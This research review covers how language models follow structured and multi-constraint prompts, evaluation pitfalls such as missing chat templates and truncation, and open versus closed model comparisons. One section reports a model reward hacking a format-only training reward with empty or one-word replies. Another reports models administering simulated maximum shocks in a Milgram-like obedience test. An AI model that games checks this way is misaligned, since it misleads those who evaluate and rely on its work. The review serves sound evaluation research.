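In *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) tried to fix the jumping prompts with more structured instructions. These raised coverage, the share of required steps that the model attempted, from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. Most of the early stopping therefore came from how the models were prompted, but models that finished the list could still follow the wrong order. Models did about 17% better when they wrote out the route themselves than when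 the prompt supplied one in the same format. Planning first made no difference in Vasileva's test, where the model had to satisfy all the constraints at once and had no route to follow.

All six models in RIFT were open, so it is unclear whether closed models lose their place as easily.

### Early and late items in a list of constraints

The order in which a prompt lists constraints on a piece of writing can affect which ones a model follows, even when they have no required sequence. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) describes a test in which models had to use a set of keywords, with each set shuffled 20 times. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included early keywords more often than late ones. Kutomanov, who reviews this research, adds that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B did the opposite. The direction of the effect can therefore differ even between two sizes of the same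 model.

The effect of a keyword's position also depends on the length of the list. According to Kutomanov's review, when IFScale lists had few keywords, errors were about equally common in the first and last thirds. At 150 to 200 keywords, models missed late keywords noticeably more often than early ones, and at the highest counts the difference faded again.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used requirements closer to office work, such as short paragraphs or a particular tone in a marketing email. Each prompt had 1 to 20 requirements, and the researchers balanced the set so that each requirement appeared at many positions. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models followed early requirements more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on late ones.

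The evidence that the first group favors early items is weaker than it looks. Lists of every length contribute to the score for position 1, but only lists of 20 contribute to the score for position 20. Nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15, which would lower the scores for late positions even if position had no effect. This can't explain the preference for late items, because it works against it. Comparing positions only within lists of the same length would show whether the preference for early items is real.

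Vasileva's data suggest that position matters little for recent models and lists of up to 12 constraints. She shuffled the constraints in each prompt and found an average absolute correlation of 0.029 between position and success. A correlation that small explains less than 0.1% of the variance. Correlation can miss cases where models neglect the middle of a list, but it would detect a steady preference for either end.

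The advice to put hard constraints first comes from Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*. They defined a constraint's difficulty by how often models failed it, then arranged the same seven constraints in 12 different orders. Each order received an index for how close it came to hardest-first:

index = (pairs in hard-to-easy order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

The index is 1 when constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. In the order hard, easy, medium, two of the three pairs put the harder constraint first and one puts it second, so the index is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

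Listing the constraints hardest-first instead of easiest-first raised Llama 3 8B's instruction-level accuracy (the share of individual constraints met) from 53% to 61%. Its prompt-level accuracy, which requires meeting all seven, rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. Qwen2.5 7B's instruction-level accuracy changed by about 5 points. The effect on Llama 3 8B varied widely by type of constraint. Its success at replying in a required language rose from 28% to 67%, but its success with required openings and endings fell from 63% to 57%, and its success with length limits barely changed. Hardest-first order is therefore a poor choice for a product that depends on a fixed closing line.

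Llama 3 8B also favoured late items in the keyword test, so a model's preference can depend on the kind of constraint. An evaluator who always uses one order may help some models and handicap others. Shuffling the constraints for each test question keeps the order from consistently favouring some models.

### Layout and placement of a long rule list

Developers can put a list of rules in the system prompt, which sets up the model's behaviour before the conversation, or in the user's message, and can write the list as bullets, plain lines, running prose or a table. Eliav tested all eight combinations of placement and format in the first experiment of the VeyraBench benchmark. Five models wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked whether they did. Five rules were always present, including a word range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or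 banned particular words.

The table shows the percentage of replies that met every rule, averaged over layouts and placements. The last column shows how many points instruction-level accuracy rose or fell when the rules moved from the system prompt to the user's message.

| Model | All 10 rules met | All 40 rules met | User message instead of system prompt, 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 24 | no clear difference |
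| Gemini Flash | 92 | 31 | −8.7 |
| Claude Haiku | 85 | 12 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 10 | +5.1 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 9 | −1.8 |

Eliav's summary gives a perfect-reply rate of zero at 80 or more rules. The detailed results show about four perfect replies out of 800 at 80 rules (three from Gemini Flash and one from Qwen 27B) and none at 120 or 160. Eliav treats this collapse as independent of layout, but when nearly every reply fails, the perfect-reply rate can't show whether one layout is better than another.

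Using Markdown, the light markup that produces headings and bullets, instead of plain text made little consistent difference to instruction-level accuracy in four models. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at five of the six rule counts, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Placing the rules in the system prompt or the user's message had a larger effect than format in four of the five models, but the better placement varied by model. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message would shift the comparison between Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash by about 15 points.

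With 40 rules written as prose, Gemini Flash's instruction-level accuracy was 18 points lower than with plain lines, while the other four models changed by less than a point. An average over the models would hide this difference. Many of the affected replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. The low score reflects this failure to deliver an answer, so it is a poor measure of how many rules the model could follow.

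### Reasoning and formatting at the same time

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that requiring a strict output format hurts reasoning. According to Fan's summary in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), restricting answers to JSON, XML or YAML lowered accuracy, and stricter restrictions lowered it more. But Fan also cites a later causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

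Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format, may lower accuracy by pushing the model away from what it would have written. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated this effect from that of requesting the format. Six open models answered maths, science and logic questions freely, then with a request for one of four formats, and then with the same request plus constrained decoding. Constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted replies from 56% to 92%. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free answers, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with constrained decoding added, so most of the loss came from the request.

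On the maths problems, Lee and colleagues found that their extraction code kept missing correct answers inside the markup, which could easily have exaggerated the loss in performance. The measured loss was smaller when they switched to a model judge.

Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt only asked for a format, and the fourth, GPT-5-nano, lost about 5 points. GPT-5.4-nano's maths score fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

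Fan asked whether the drop in performance comes from the format itself or from the long instructions that come with it. Fan's JSON prompt required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer, while a control prompt required the same content in ordinary prose. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 hard competition maths problems, averaged over three runs.

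| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions alone lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores by 8 or 9 points. Putting the same content into JSON lowered Haiku's score by a further 28 points and GPT-4o-mini's by a further 19. Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning draw on the same limited capacity, and a strong model has enough for both.

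Haiku lost accuracy mostly because it ran out of tokens. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of its JSON replies, and with a limit of 8,192 its accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its accuracy with the short prompt. Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy with the short prompt, but on problems both solved, Haiku typically used seven times as many tokens. The limit doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, since none of its replies hit the limit and quadrupling it raised the score only from 34% to 36%.

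The size of the required structure also matters. With a light JSON format that had one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, about the same as without JSON. This helps reconcile the two studies. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, and they also used simple formats with a reasoning field and an answer field. Leaving out the reasoning field can lower scores sharply. GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON had room only for the answer, compared with 59% in the light format.

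Fan's evidence about the strongest models is weaker. When the full JSON test was repeated later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but if that is wrong, the JSON requirement can lower Sonnet's score too. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be chance (p = 0.09).

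### Formatting rules alongside a second task

Even a small formatting rule can interfere with the task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined rules from IFEval, such as writing only in capitals, with questions from other benchmarks. In the most striking case, a formatting rule cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on GSM8K's school maths problems from 93% to 27%.

In that comparison, the 93% is for one problem without a formatting rule, and the 27% is for three problems in one prompt with a rule. Mittal didn't test three problems without a rule, so we can't tell how much of the fall the rule caused. For a single problem, adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 11. With five problems, o4-mini scored 54%, twice its score with three, which is hard to explain if the number of problems alone caused the fall.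 *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) also describes a loss of this kind, so the rule probably does lower accuracy, but 7 points is a better estimate of its effect here than 66.

Maths problems also interfered with formatting. When Mittal added one to an IFEval writing task, compliance with the formatting rule fell by 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a reply and changed little for bans on commas or particular words. In one case o4-mini had to write a rap that finished with "Peace!" and summarise a news article. It ended the rap correctly, then wrote the summary, and the program counted a violation because "Peace!" was no longer the end of the reply. In many of the 187 failures that Mittal examined, the model similarly applied the rule only to the first task. Some failures that look like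 forgetting may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous prompt.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If formatting interferes with reasoning, the two can be done in separate steps. Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely in one call and convert the answer to the required format in a second. Compared with answering and formatting in a single step, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. Letting the model reason privately before giving a formatted answer produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but worsened accuracy in 11 combinations.

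When a second call converts a model's free-form answer to the required format, it may also change the answer. Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher on graduate-level science questions with two calls than when it only answered freely. Reformatting can't make a wrong answer right, so either the tidier reply was easier to score or the model, which saw the question again in the second prompt, re-solved some questions. An evaluator can check by counting how often the answer changes between calls.

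Fan got a similar recovery within one reply by telling the model to think in plain language first and then write the JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54% to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37% to 57%, close to its 60% without JSON. GPT-4o scored 58%, above its 53% without JSON, so the two-phase instructions probably also helped it reason.

These remedies change what the score measures. A model that succeeds with two calls can solve the problem and produce the format separately, but it may still fail when it has to do both at once. The two-call score suits a product that will also make two calls, which use roughly twice as many tokens. It would mislead someone whose product has to return JSON in one call without private reasoning.

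### Repeating instructions and splitting prompts

Mittal reports that a reminder at the end of the prompt restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. But the improved prompt also stated the formatting rule under a heading in capitals and dropped the original writing task, leaving only the benchmark question. With one maths problem, replies were about half as long. Removing the writing task also made clear which part of the reply the rule covered.

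Mittal's experiment with up to five rules allows a fairer comparison because it used prompts with and without a closing reminder. The reminder raised the share of replies that met every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In some conditions it lowered the share by 20 or 30 points, but with ten prompts per condition that is only two or three replies. A general reminder therefore seems to help a little, and the recovery to 90% or more must be due in large part to the other changes.

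Repeating instructions can improve performance more in a long conversation. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which users add requirements during a dialogue of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22 points on average. The models no longer had to search the conversation for the requirements, so the higher score measures how well they follow requirements listed together, and the difference between the two scores measures how much performance drops when they have to find the requirements themselves.

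Splitting a prompt across several turns can make the task harder. Zeng and colleagues also gave the constraints one at a time and scored the final reply. With the easiest constraints first, Llama 3 8B's instruction-level accuracy was 44%, compared with 53% when it received the same constraints together. Putting the hardest first raised the multi-turn score by about 25 points. A later revision may break a constraint that an earlier draft met, which can't happen when all the constraints arrive at once.

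Mittal recommends separate prompts for complicated format requirements but didn't test them. RIFT's baseline shows how much splitting a prompt can improve accuracy when the questions are independent. gpt-oss-120b answered 85% of the questions correctly one at a time and 55% in a linear list. The first figure better measures its general knowledge. The second also depends on whether the model can keep track of its position in a long list, which matters to anyone who plans to send the questions in one batch.

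## Why some open chat models ignore structured prompts or write empty analysis

A model that loses its place in a long list is at least working on the list. Open chat models sometimes fail in stranger ways when a prompt has several parts:

- Phi-4 mostly returned nothing when it received science questions without its chat template.
- Gemma 2 9B replied to a school maths problem about two siblings' ages by restating the problem, then offered to help with any other questions.
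- Qwen2.5 7B, after a course of extra training, answered a request for a chapter of alternate history with the single word "China". In other replies it wrote section headings with nothing under them.
- The standard version of Qwen2.5 7B derived a formula in quantum mechanics correctly, then made a false step that took it to one of the multiple-choice options. Its analysis did not support its answer.

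These failures have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Some are in the software around the model, so it makes sense to rule those out first.

### One message with and without its chat template

Suppose a user asks a model to name two risks of storing passwords as plain text, under the heading "Risks". The table shows what the model receives when the software applies the chat template correctly, doesn't apply it, or applies it without the last marker.

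| Part of the text | Correct template | No template | Last marker missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's message | present | absent | present |
| The request | present | present | present |
| Marker that closes the user's message | present | absent | present |
| Marker that opens the model's reply | present | absent | absent |

With the correct chat template, the natural continuation of a request is an answer. Without speaker markers, the request looks like part of an unfinished document, so the model may continue the document or stop immediately. Markers from a different model can cause similar problems because the model wasn't trained to treat them as boundaries between speakers.

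In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) tested six open chat models on GPQA using lm-evaluation-harness without a chat template. The extraction code couldn't read 89% of Phi-4's replies on GPQA Diamond, the harder subset, or 91% on the main set. Adding instructions about the answer format raised both figures to 100%.

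Yan and colleagues then built their own setup, with the right template for each model, a more detailed prompt and tags around the answer. The table compares scores from the two setups on GPQA Diamond, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, harness | Accuracy, own setup | Unreadable, harness | Unreadable, own setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 4 | 58 | 89 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
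| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 30 | 45 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 21 | 34 | 29 |

Phi-4 went from last place to first in the new setup. The template, prompt and tags all changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect. But better instructions without a template had made Phi-4 worse, which suggests that the template was essential. Llama 3.1 8B still produced many unreadable replies, possibly because they ran too long.

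Leaving out the template hardly affected the Qwen models, so an evaluator who tested the harness on one of them would have seen nothing wrong.

A readable reply doesn't prove that the setup is right. On 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, the harness could read all of Phi-4's replies, but only 52% were correct. Phi-4 scored 91% when it first had to write a general formula and a program then put in the numbers. Gemma 2 rose from 21% to 70% in the same comparison and solved the problem about the siblings that it had previously only restated. The change of method may explain part of these gains.

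The most direct test is to print the complete text that the model receives, including markers, and compare it with an example from the model's developer. If a hosting company applies the template without showing the result, the evaluator can send the same prompts to a local copy of the model with a known template and compare the replies.

### When the reasoning runs past the limit

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* applied the chat template to every model, so a missing template can't explain the results of Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The table shows the range of its results over three kinds of prompt, in percent. The lenient reading searches the whole reply for a likely answer.

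| Benchmark | Official accuracy | Lenient accuracy | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8–4.2 | 44.5–50.8 | 95.8–98.3 |
| MATH, levels 1 to 3 | 1.3–3.8 | 34.0–45.0 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.7–30.3 | 45.8–84.9 | 0 |

On MATH, the code extracted something from every reply, but what it extracted was nearly always wrong. Counting missing answers would have revealed the problem on GSM8K but not on MATH.

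The researchers blame the format of the replies, which often repeated the instructions and reasoned at length without reaching a clearly marked answer. A likely reason is the length limit, which was 512 tokens on GSM8K. The average reply there had nearly 2,000 characters, and English text has roughly four characters per token, so a typical reply probably used almost the whole limit. The MATH replies were similarly close to their limit of 1,024 tokens. If the software cut replies off mid-reasoning, even the lenient score is a poor measure of the model's ability, since the last number in an unfinished solution may be an intermediate result.

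An evaluator can easily check whether the output limit is cutting replies short. Most inference software reports whether a reply ended by itself or hit the limit, and the evaluator can also rerun a few dozen items with a much higher limit. If the missing answers then appear, the original limit was too low.

The ARC-Challenge prompts also made the task harder by telling the models to give only the answer. A further test allowed up to four short reasoning steps, followed by the answer on a marked last line. Average accuracy across four models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, rose from 58% to 89%. Banning visible reasoning evidently hurts some models' performance, though the marked line probably also made the answers easier for the code to extract.

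The same model also scored far too high on a version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. It answered between 99.6% and 100% of the questions correctly, but the correct answer was always option A. After the researchers shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the extraction code, the model scored between 0.6% and 10%, below the 24% it would have earned by always choosing A.

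### Lost instructions and compressed weights

Some chat models have no separate place for a system message. Google's Gemma 2, for example, has only user and model roles. Depending on the software, a system message may cause an error, become part of the user's message or disappear. If a message that disappears contained the required headings, the model will seem to ignore them. To test for this, an evaluator can put one simple rule in the system message, such as ending every reply with a particular word, and then move the rule to the user's message. Eliav found that this move usually changes compliance by less than 10 points, so a jump from almost no compliance to almost full compliance suggests that the system message didn't reach the model.

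Long prompts can lose text too. To save memory, programs for running models locally often set the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, well below the model's maximum. Some drop whatever doesn't fit without an error message. If the beginning is cut, the model receives only the end of the prompt and answers only the last part. To detect this, the evaluator can place a different code word at the start, middle and end of the prompt and ask for all three. An even simpler check is to compare the number of input tokens the software reports with the expected number.

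Many people run open models that have been quantized. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's calculations. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* inspected the models after loading and confirmed that all of them used 16-bit numbers, so quantization doesn't explain the failures of Phi-4-Reasoning. Where quantization is a possible cause, evaluators can test it by running the same prompts on the full and quantized versions with everything else unchanged. The results of the two versions have to differ by more than the results of two runs of the same version.

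### The same model from different hosts

A company that hosts an open model chooses its precision, template, length limits and inference software, so the model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator is testing. *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) provides a small, unplanned comparison of two listings of the same model. In October 2025, the researchers tested 256 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 85% of the tests through its free listing and 75% through its paid one.

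With 20 tests, that difference is only two answers, which could easily be chance, but it put the two listings four places apart in a table of the best models. A proper test would send a larger set of prompts to several hosts, repeat each prompt, and include a local copy whose settings the evaluator controls.

Hosting can also fail completely. Young and colleagues first asked all 331 models on OpenRouter for the capital of France, and 75 of them didn't return the right answer in time. Some of those failures came from server errors or usage limits. Without this check, the study would have recorded them as failures to follow instructions.

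The main tests allowed 10 seconds per reply, compared with 30 for the question about France, and the shorter limit could have penalised slow models. But 99.4% of the calls succeeded. If that figure counts timeouts as failures, timeouts affected at most about 30 of the 5,120 results, far too few to explain why ten models passed no tests.

### Training and size

Some models don't copy a format that the prompt demonstrates, even when the software works. *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) tested 71 open and closed models on reading numbers in Arabic text, such as prices and dates. It used four prompts, with or without solved examples and with or without step-by-step reasoning. A reply counted as structured if it marked its answer in a recognised way, for instance with the Arabic phrase for "the final answer". Otherwise the extraction code used a cruder method, usually taking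 the last number in the reply.

The models often read the number correctly without copying the format of the examples. When given three examples that included reasoning, they read 80% of the numbers correctly on average, but only 34% of their replies were structured. Six models gave structured replies at least 90% of the time, while 44 did so less than 10% of the time.

Alhumud and colleagues illustrate this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 99% accuracy and 93% unstructured replies. The 99% comes from the prompt whose examples showed no reasoning, and the average over all models with that prompt was also 93% unstructured. If Gemini's 93% comes from the same prompt, Gemini was no worse than average at copying the format, which makes it a weaker example than it seems.

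Gemini's accuracy was only 30% with the reasoning examples. Cut-off replies or extraction errors are a more plausible cause than lost ability, since longer examples are unlikely to have made the model unable to read numbers. Reading a few of the replies would show the cause.

Other models scored much higher with examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 27% without examples and 99% with examples that included reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% without examples, 48% with plain ones and 98% with reasoning. These models can't have learned to read Arabic numbers from three examples, so they must have learned what kind of answer to give. Alhumud and colleagues conclude that no prompting strategy can turn a weak instruction follower into a strong one. That goes beyond their evidence, which covers four prompts.

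A model's size does not reliably predict how well it follows instructions. In the study by Young and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b's free listing passed as many tests as the much larger gpt-oss-120b, and both did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 256 models passed 43.7% of the tests on average, and individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Models often carried out single steps correctly but lost track of the task between steps. The hardest test, which had a pass rate of 2.7%, required them to remove the vowels and spaces from a phrase, reverse it, add hyphens and convert it to lowercase.

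The 43.7% figure is not a good measure of how well models handle structured analysis. Manipulating letters is unusually hard for language models because they process tokens, not single characters. Also, half of the published prompts only tell the model to output a given text exactly. Young and colleagues describe one test as finding the first prime number after 10,000, but the printed prompt already contains the answer, 10007. Two thirds of the models passed it, while 96% copied a whole sentence about a tower in Paris. Either the printed prompts differ from the ones the researchers used, or these tests measured copying.

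Copying tests are useful for diagnosis because they require no knowledge. A model that can't copy one line on request probably has a faulty setup or a serious weakness in following instructions. If it copies reliably and handles each part of a structured prompt separately, but drops parts when the prompt combines them, the structure probably overloads it. Running a larger model from the same family on the same prompts then shows whether size helps.

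### Training that rewards only the form

Developers can accidentally train a model to write empty answers. In one common method, the model writes many replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. IFTrain is a public training set for this method, and its program checks constraints on words and format, much as IFEval does. In the training runs that *LIFT* describes, a reply earned the full reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 if it didn't, whether or not it answered the question.

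Qwen2.5 7B learned to exploit this. By step 180 of training it was earning the full reward, while the median length of its replies had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words. The request that produced "China" had asked for a chapter about the Chinese revolution of 1911 in which no word appears more than four times, a constraint that a one-word reply meets. Another prompt asked for the number of solutions to an equation and for quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model wrote numbers in nested quotation marks, counting up to 427, and again earned the full reward.

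*LIFT* proposes an alternative, LIFT-Train, which asks for documents with an outline. It keeps constraints such as word counts but adds requirements about content, such as that a section must describe the origins of a tournament. A model judge checks these, and a program checks that every heading has at least one paragraph under it. After 390 training steps on IFTrain, 38% of the model's replies had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. Training on LIFT-Train produced no such replies at any point.

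Part of that contrast comes from the tasks, since a request for a whole document produces a longer reply. The researchers therefore also trained on LIFT-Train prompts without outlines, which look more like those in IFTrain, and the replies didn't collapse, though the topics still differed. Results on other benchmarks are less convincing because the differences are small enough that they could be noise. On two tests that also judge content, IFTrain lowered scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, and LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3.

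A reward that includes content requirements can still be exploited. *LIFT* states that a reply meeting only the formatting constraints would score close to zero, but its formula allows a higher score. The outline counts for 10% of the score and all other constraints for 90%, including word counts, capitalisation and the choice of language. If these make up half of the other constraints, a text without relevant content could still earn about half the marks. The judge is also lenient, accepting 45 of the 78 replies that human annotators had rejected.

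A reply can pass a format check by including the headings Risk, Evidence and Recommendation, even if there is no analysis under them. A model that knows the subject but has learned to write as little as possible can produce the same three headings as a model that knows nothing. If both are equally likely to pass, the result isn't evidence of whether a model knows the subject. Empty sections also don't prove that a model can't do the analysis, since training may have changed what it writes without erasing what it knows.

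An evaluator can check whether the model has the relevant knowledge by asking the same question without the headings. If the model then gives a substantial answer, it had the knowledge, and the structured prompt failed to bring it out. To check for generic text, the evaluator can replace the case with a very different one, such as a bakery's delivery schedule instead of a hospital's password system. If the text under Risk stays almost the same, the model is filling in the headings without analyzing the case.

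*LIFT* shows that this kind of training can produce empty answers in one 7-billion-parameter model. Many developers don't publish their rewards in enough detail to tell whether the same thing happened to a particular chat model.

### Checking whether the analysis supports the answer

In the quantum mechanics example, Qwen2.5 7B correctly derived an expression with the coefficients 1 − 3p/4 and p/4. It then switched to 1 − p and p/3, which appeared in one of the options. The two expressions are equivalent if p is redefined, but the model justified the change with incorrect algebra instead of redefining p. Even a correct answer letter would therefore be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

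Yan and colleagues developed a method that exposes such gaps. The model first answers the question without seeing the options. A second step receives only the written analysis and the options, and has to pick the option that best fits the analysis without solving the problem itself. If the analysis is wrong or empty, the second step has little basis for picking the right option.

When Phi-4 performed the second step, its own score on GPQA Diamond fell from 58% to 52%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 21% to 33%. The gap between the best and worst of the six models shrank from 37 points to 20. Yan and colleagues conclude that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models.

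Some of that narrowing follows from the scoring. The second step must always choose an option, so it is right about a quarter of the time even when the analysis is useless. In the standard test, an unreadable reply scored zero. Llama's replies were unreadable 29% of the time, so guessing alone would add about 7 points to its score. The method is therefore more useful for finding analyses that don't lead to the model's answer than for measuring the gap between models.

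### Refusals that look like format errors

A model may also break the format because it is refusing the task. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience study for 11 open models. The model played the person who gives electric shocks, and the experimenter's and victim's lines were scripted. After each wrong answer from the victim, the experimenter told the model to press the next of 12 buttons. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times.

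Every reply had to begin with the word PRESSED or REFUSE. A reply that only explained why the shocks were wrong was in substance a refusal, but the software treated it as invalid, discarded it and prompted the model again, and the next reply might begin with PRESSED. Depending on the condition, 33% to 62% of replies from gpt-oss-120b and 32% to 48% of replies from gpt-oss-20b were invalid.

Suppose a model complies with 50 of 100 requests and refuses the rest, and half of its refusals leave out the required word. The software accepts all 50 replies that comply but only 25 of the refusals, so the model appears to comply 67% of the time instead of 50%.

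Other models refused in the correct format. Kimi K2.5 produced almost no invalid replies and never gave the strongest shock in 240 trials. Gemma 3n also produced almost none, but it gave the strongest shock in most of its trials. A low rate of format errors therefore does not indicate whether a model is willing to do the task.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy haven't yet confirmed that most of the invalid replies were refusals. The gpt-oss models use their own elaborate chat format, so a template error at the host could also have caused some of the invalid replies.

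An ordinary evaluation can also record a refusal as a formatting failure or a wrong answer. If a model declines to analyse a security flaw, for example, its short apology won't contain the headings the scoring code requires. This is a serious error in a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses may still be capable of the task. An evaluator can read a sample of the invalid replies and sort them into refusals, cut-off texts, empty replies and others. They can also put a harmless subject into the same template. If the headings return, the original subject probably caused the problem. It also helps to give the model a permitted way to decline, and to count invalid replies separately instead of retrying without recording them.

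### Which causes are specific to open models

Mistakes with templates, context settings and compressed weights are mainly a risk with open models, because the developer of a closed model handles the setup. But outsiders can't inspect that setup, and it can change without notice, as Fan suspected it had with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Limits on reply length affect both groups. In Fan's study, they cut off many JSON replies from the closed model Claude Haiku 4.5.

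Difficulty with demonstrated formats isn't specific to open models. The six models that reached 90% structured replies in the Arabic study were evenly split between open (Llama 3.1 405B, Command A and Qwen3 235B) and closed (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen3 Max). Rewards that check only form could also distort a closed model, but outsiders can't repeat its training to find out. Refusals can break a required format in any chat model. Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested only open models, so their results don't show whether this happens less often in closed ones.

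## Comparing open and closed models on the same instructions

Open models trail closed ones in general capability, so they might follow instructions slightly worse even in a fair test. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, they took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model to have a higher estimated score raises the lag to six months. The best open model was on average 8 index points behind the leading model on the same day (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

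An earlier estimate of the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily on public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. The 2026 estimate also predates Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, which appear in some of the comparisons below. It doesn't measure instruction following separately, so it can't be used to explain why a model ignores half of a prompt.

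### Constraints on one section or on the whole reply

Each of the 784 tasks in LIFT-Bench, the test set in *LIFT*, is to write a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline and attach each constraint to one section, such as requiring the history section to be in German. The rest have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole reply, as in IFEval. *LIFT* tested ten closed and seven open models, running each model eight times on each task. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 13 of the 17 models. The last column weights the two kinds of task equally.

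| Model | Access | One section | Whole reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8 | open | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
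| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | closed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | open | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Two open models have the highest averages. GPT-5.5 leads on section-level constraints but ranks fifth on whole-reply constraints among the nine models that *LIFT* discusses in detail. It ranks sixth among all 17 because GLM-5.2 also beats it. A company comparing GPT-5.5 with Kimi K3 would find either a tie or a 13-point lead for Kimi K3, the open model, depending on the kind of task it used.

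Small closed models also score lower when prompts contain more constraints. GPT-5 nano's score on short documents fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints to 0.47 with the most. The researchers also measured how a section's score changes when its own constraints stay the same but the prompt adds constraints to other sections. With each step up in the number of constraints, the score fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5 nano, 4.7 for the open Qwen3 32B, 3.5 for the closed Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 0.4 each for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, then, adding constraints to other sections mostly hurt smaller models, both open and closed.

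Post-training also affects scores. GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, yet it scores 18 points lower on whole-reply constraints, a larger gap than the 13 points between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5.

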